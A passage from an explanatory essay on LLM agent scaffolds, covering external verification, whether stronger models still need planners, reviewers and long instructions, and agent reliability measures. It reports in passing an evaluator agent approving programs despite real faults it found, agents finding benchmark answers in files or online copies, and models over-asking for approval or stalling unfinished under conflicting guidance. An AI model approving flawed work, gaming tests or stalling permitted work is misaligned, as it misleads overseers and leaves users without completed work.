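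Running code tests it independently of the model's training and of how convincing the code looks. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, it fails, even if every model on the panel approved it. This is probably why the Lean compiler helped the agent that translated theorems far more than any of its other tools.

An external test that reliably picks out a correct answer also lets a group of agents succeed when only one of them is right, as in what engineers call a parallel system. With such a test, three agents that are each right 40% of the time would succeed 78% of the time. With majority voting, they would succeed only 35% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

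A test covers only what its author thought of, so ChatDev and MetaGPT approved chess programs without trying an illegal move. When one model writes both a program and its tests, it can misread the request the same way in both, and the tests will pass. The statement of what counts as correct has to come from elsewhere, such as a person or an existing standard, as it does for a proof in Lean.

Many tasks produce nothing that can be checked by running it. An agent with a legal question can look up the statute instead, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources rather than adding more votes. Looking up the statute is a weaker check than a compiler, because a model still has to read the text and may misread it in the same way other models would. But unlike another vote, it adds information the models didn't already have.

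## Do stronger models remove the problem?

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so the results may not hold for newer ones. One prediction is that the harm fades with stronger models, because they ignore components they don't need and recover from the errors they receive. The opposing prediction is that stronger models need less help, so each component helps less but still costs money, takes time and introduces new errors. Liu's results could support either prediction, since the gap between the best combination and the full set shrank with larger models and disappeared on Claude Haiku 4.5.

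The formula for reflection shows what separates the two predictions. Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of wrong answers, whichever model it works with:

| Success rate without review | Most the reviewer can add | Share of right answers it can break before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 20% |
| 90% | 3 points | 3.3% |
| 98% | 0.6 points | 0.6% |

As the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 98%, the rate at which the reviewer breaks right answers has to fall more than thirtyfold for the reviewer to do no net harm. The first prediction holds if the rate falls that fast; otherwise, the reviewer breaks more answers than it repairs. The table is also based on the assumption that the tasks stay the same, but developers tend to give a stronger model harder work, which lowers its success rate and gives the reviewer more to repair.

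### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

The most detailed account of removing components is a 2026 engineering post by Anthropic on scaffolds that build whole applications over several hours. An earlier scaffold ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish too soon when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Summarising older conversation didn't solve this, so the scaffold cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. These resets took extra time and tokens, and the notes had to contain everything the next agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't finish early, so the resets became what Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "dead weight".

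The engineer then built a scaffold with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time in stretches called sprints, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to find faults. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what counted as finished.

The engineer asked both this scaffold and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the scaffold's was playable. But the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much, which may explain much of the difference, and the post describes only one run of each.

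In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then judged them minor and approved the program. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before the evaluator was useful.

The engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold by removing many parts at once. Quality fell, and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, which came out during this work, the generator could build coherently for over two hours without sprints. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it checked the work at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that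 the record button captured no sound.

Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and that this limit rises with each new model. This agrees with the second prediction for a fixed task, but a component can be as useful as before on the harder tasks that become possible. The published results don't include a run of Opus 4.6 with sprints, so they don't show whether sprints had become harmful or merely unnecessary.

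### Cutting the instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI have also shortened the standing instructions of their coding agents. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of these instructions from Claude Code for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Many of the old rules were meant to prevent mistakes that earlier models made. One rule was to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some complex code. The new rule is to match the style of the surrounding code.

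Some of the old text clashed with other instructions. A single request could contain instructions both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, so the conflicts no longer did much harm, but resolving them took extra reasoning. Each prediction was therefore partly right in this case. The 80% figure overstates how much guidance had become useless, though, because Anthropic moved some of it, such as the code review instructions, into separate files that the model loads when needed.

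OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports a larger effect. In a sample of internal tests of coding agents, leaner instructions raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. If these figures are right, the extra text was making a strong model perform worse. OpenAI calls the ranges directional, and the guide doesn't describe the tasks or the prompts, so the figures are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The guide advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests. It recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness, along with clear limits on what the agent may do without approval. It also advises stating those limits only once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe actions.

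A model that follows instructions more closely may also follow bad ones more closely, whereas the first prediction assumes that a stronger model can tell which ones to ignore. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra handles long instructions better than its predecessors but is also more sensitive to the contents of its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a single file can make it pause and leave work unfinished. This is erroneous coupling in a recent frontier model, and an improvement in ability made it worse. Because of this sensitivity, OpenAI recommends checking every file that gives the model guidance and telling the model whose instructions take priority.

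The laboratories are also still adding components. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide, which recommends shorter prompts, also introduces a feature that lets the model direct several subagents at once. Claude Code now saves memories automatically. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a far larger team of agents than earlier models had worked in. Developers' own scaffolds may be getting simpler partly because the model's supplier now provides the components.

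### The same model in simple and elaborate scaffolds

In the developers' accounts, the model and the scaffold often changed together. Comparing scaffolds on one model avoids this problem. The usual minimal scaffold is mini-SWE-agent. As *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes it, the model writes shell commands, receives their output and has no other tools.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds, Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. Four models worked through 58 chains of requests, in which each request built on the same program. None of the fuller scaffolds raised the share of chains completed at the first attempt for any model. Depending on the model and scaffold, 67% to 90% of chains had the same result as with mini-SWE-agent. In 264 cases, both mini-SWE-agent and the fuller scaffold failed on a chain, and in 139 of these they first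 failed at the same request, which suggests that the difficulty often lay in the task or the model.

With only 58 chains and one attempt at each, the margin of error for each comparison is roughly 8 to 15 points, estimated from the share of matching results. A modest benefit from a fuller scaffold could therefore have gone undetected, but a large one on these tasks is unlikely.

Scaffolds can differ much more in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

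These results fit an idea in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. It suggests that success rises with scaffold complexity at first and then levels off. Its supporting examples include mini-SWE-agent's reported score of about 74% on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The study presents the idea as an intuition, because confirming it would require testing scaffolds of measured complexity with the same model and tasks.

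A poor scaffold can still hold back a strong model. On CORE-Bench, the test with the faulty grading code, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold using Claude Code than with an older one, according to Princeton University's agent leaderboard, *HAL*, though some of the gain came from corrected grading. For coding, strong models still need a scaffold that gives them good access to their tools, but they seem to need little else from it.

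### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

An average score doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
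- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

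Accuracy can rise without making an agent dependable. Suppose an agent always solves 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest. A newer model still solves the first group every time and now solves the others half the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the chance of solving a randomly chosen task five times in a row rises only from 60% to 61%, because the new model is unreliable on the tasks it gained.

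For a task with success rate *p*, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of the outcome as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example, the average score falls from 1 to 0.6 while accuracy rises.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

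The current scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* are somewhat more encouraging than the study's summary. The four most accurate agents, which were right 75% to 80% of the time, also had the four highest scores for consistent outcomes, between 0.81 and 0.87. This suggests that high accuracy brings some consistency. However, with five runs per task, a score of 0.85 means that the agent had mixed results on 16% to 23% of tasks, which is a serious problem if it works unsupervised.

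Low accuracy can also produce high consistency. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 0.80 on consistency because it failed the same tasks every time. The overall reliability score also had less room to rise than accuracy, because robustness makes up a third of it and every agent already scored at least 0.84 on robustness.

The consistency scores have changed since the February preprint. Its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The final version corrects the formula. The researchers also closed several gaps that had let agents find GAIA's answers, either in a file that contained them or in copies online.

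Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving a model's accuracy guarantees consistency only when the accuracy is perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A user can learn to avoid the tasks an agent always fails, but has to check everything if the agent fails different tasks each time.

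The study can't show whether extra components make an agent more or less consistent, because it used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

### Which faults can a better model cure?

A stronger model can avoid an error if its context already contains everything it needs. Such errors include misreading an instruction, losing track of a long build and finishing too early. Anthropic's engineer could drop the resets and the sprints because newer models made fewer of these errors.

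Stronger models can also recover from many errors they can see. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults in tools and logins, and most agents did nearly as well as before. But this doesn't mean they would notice a silent fault, such as a tool returning half the rows of a table, as one did in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

Even a stronger model can't recover information that it never received and can't look up. If a planner omits a customer's deadline from its message, the next agent can at best notice that something is missing and ask. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, but this helps only if another agent or a person can answer.

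The same problem occurs when an agent shortens its own context, because nobody can be sure what later steps will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log of each session outside the context, and the agent can retrieve earlier events from it. The log only helps if the agent looks for the information at the right time, which a better model is more likely to do, but even a better model can't recover information that wasn't kept.

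A better model can't raise the turn limit either. It might combine two searches into one call, but only if the scaffold allows it. Vats and Golev found that each scaffold had its own typical failures, which recurred with both models. With the OpenHands SDK, agents tended to fail at checking their work or run out of turns. With OpenCode, they tended to sit idle until time ran out. Changing the model would probably not have fixed these failures.

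Missing tools cause a similar problem. Princeton's researchers found that their scaffold had been failing every GAIA task with an Excel spreadsheet because it lacked a software package. Anthropic's evaluator couldn't process the music that the program produced, so it could do little to judge its quality. A model that processes sound might fix this, but better reasoning about text would not.

Some limits in a scaffold become a problem only as models improve. Anthropic at first gave each agent a single environment, because earlier models couldn't manage several. Newer models could, and the single environment limited them. If that environment failed, the agent lost all its work. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to look for restrictions to lift as well as components to remove.

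### What nobody has tested on the newest models

The experiments described earlier that tested every combination of components did not include any GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. As of late November 2026, the newest models in Princeton's reliability study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it had no results for Claude Opus 4.8. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

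Anthropic's account of Opus 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra cover newer models but mainly concern instructions. Neither reports a controlled test of adding or removing a separate planner, memory or reviewer. Time horizons have grown quickly, so these models probably don't need such components on many tasks that required them a year ago. It is an open question whether an unnecessary component still harms them, and on which tasks.
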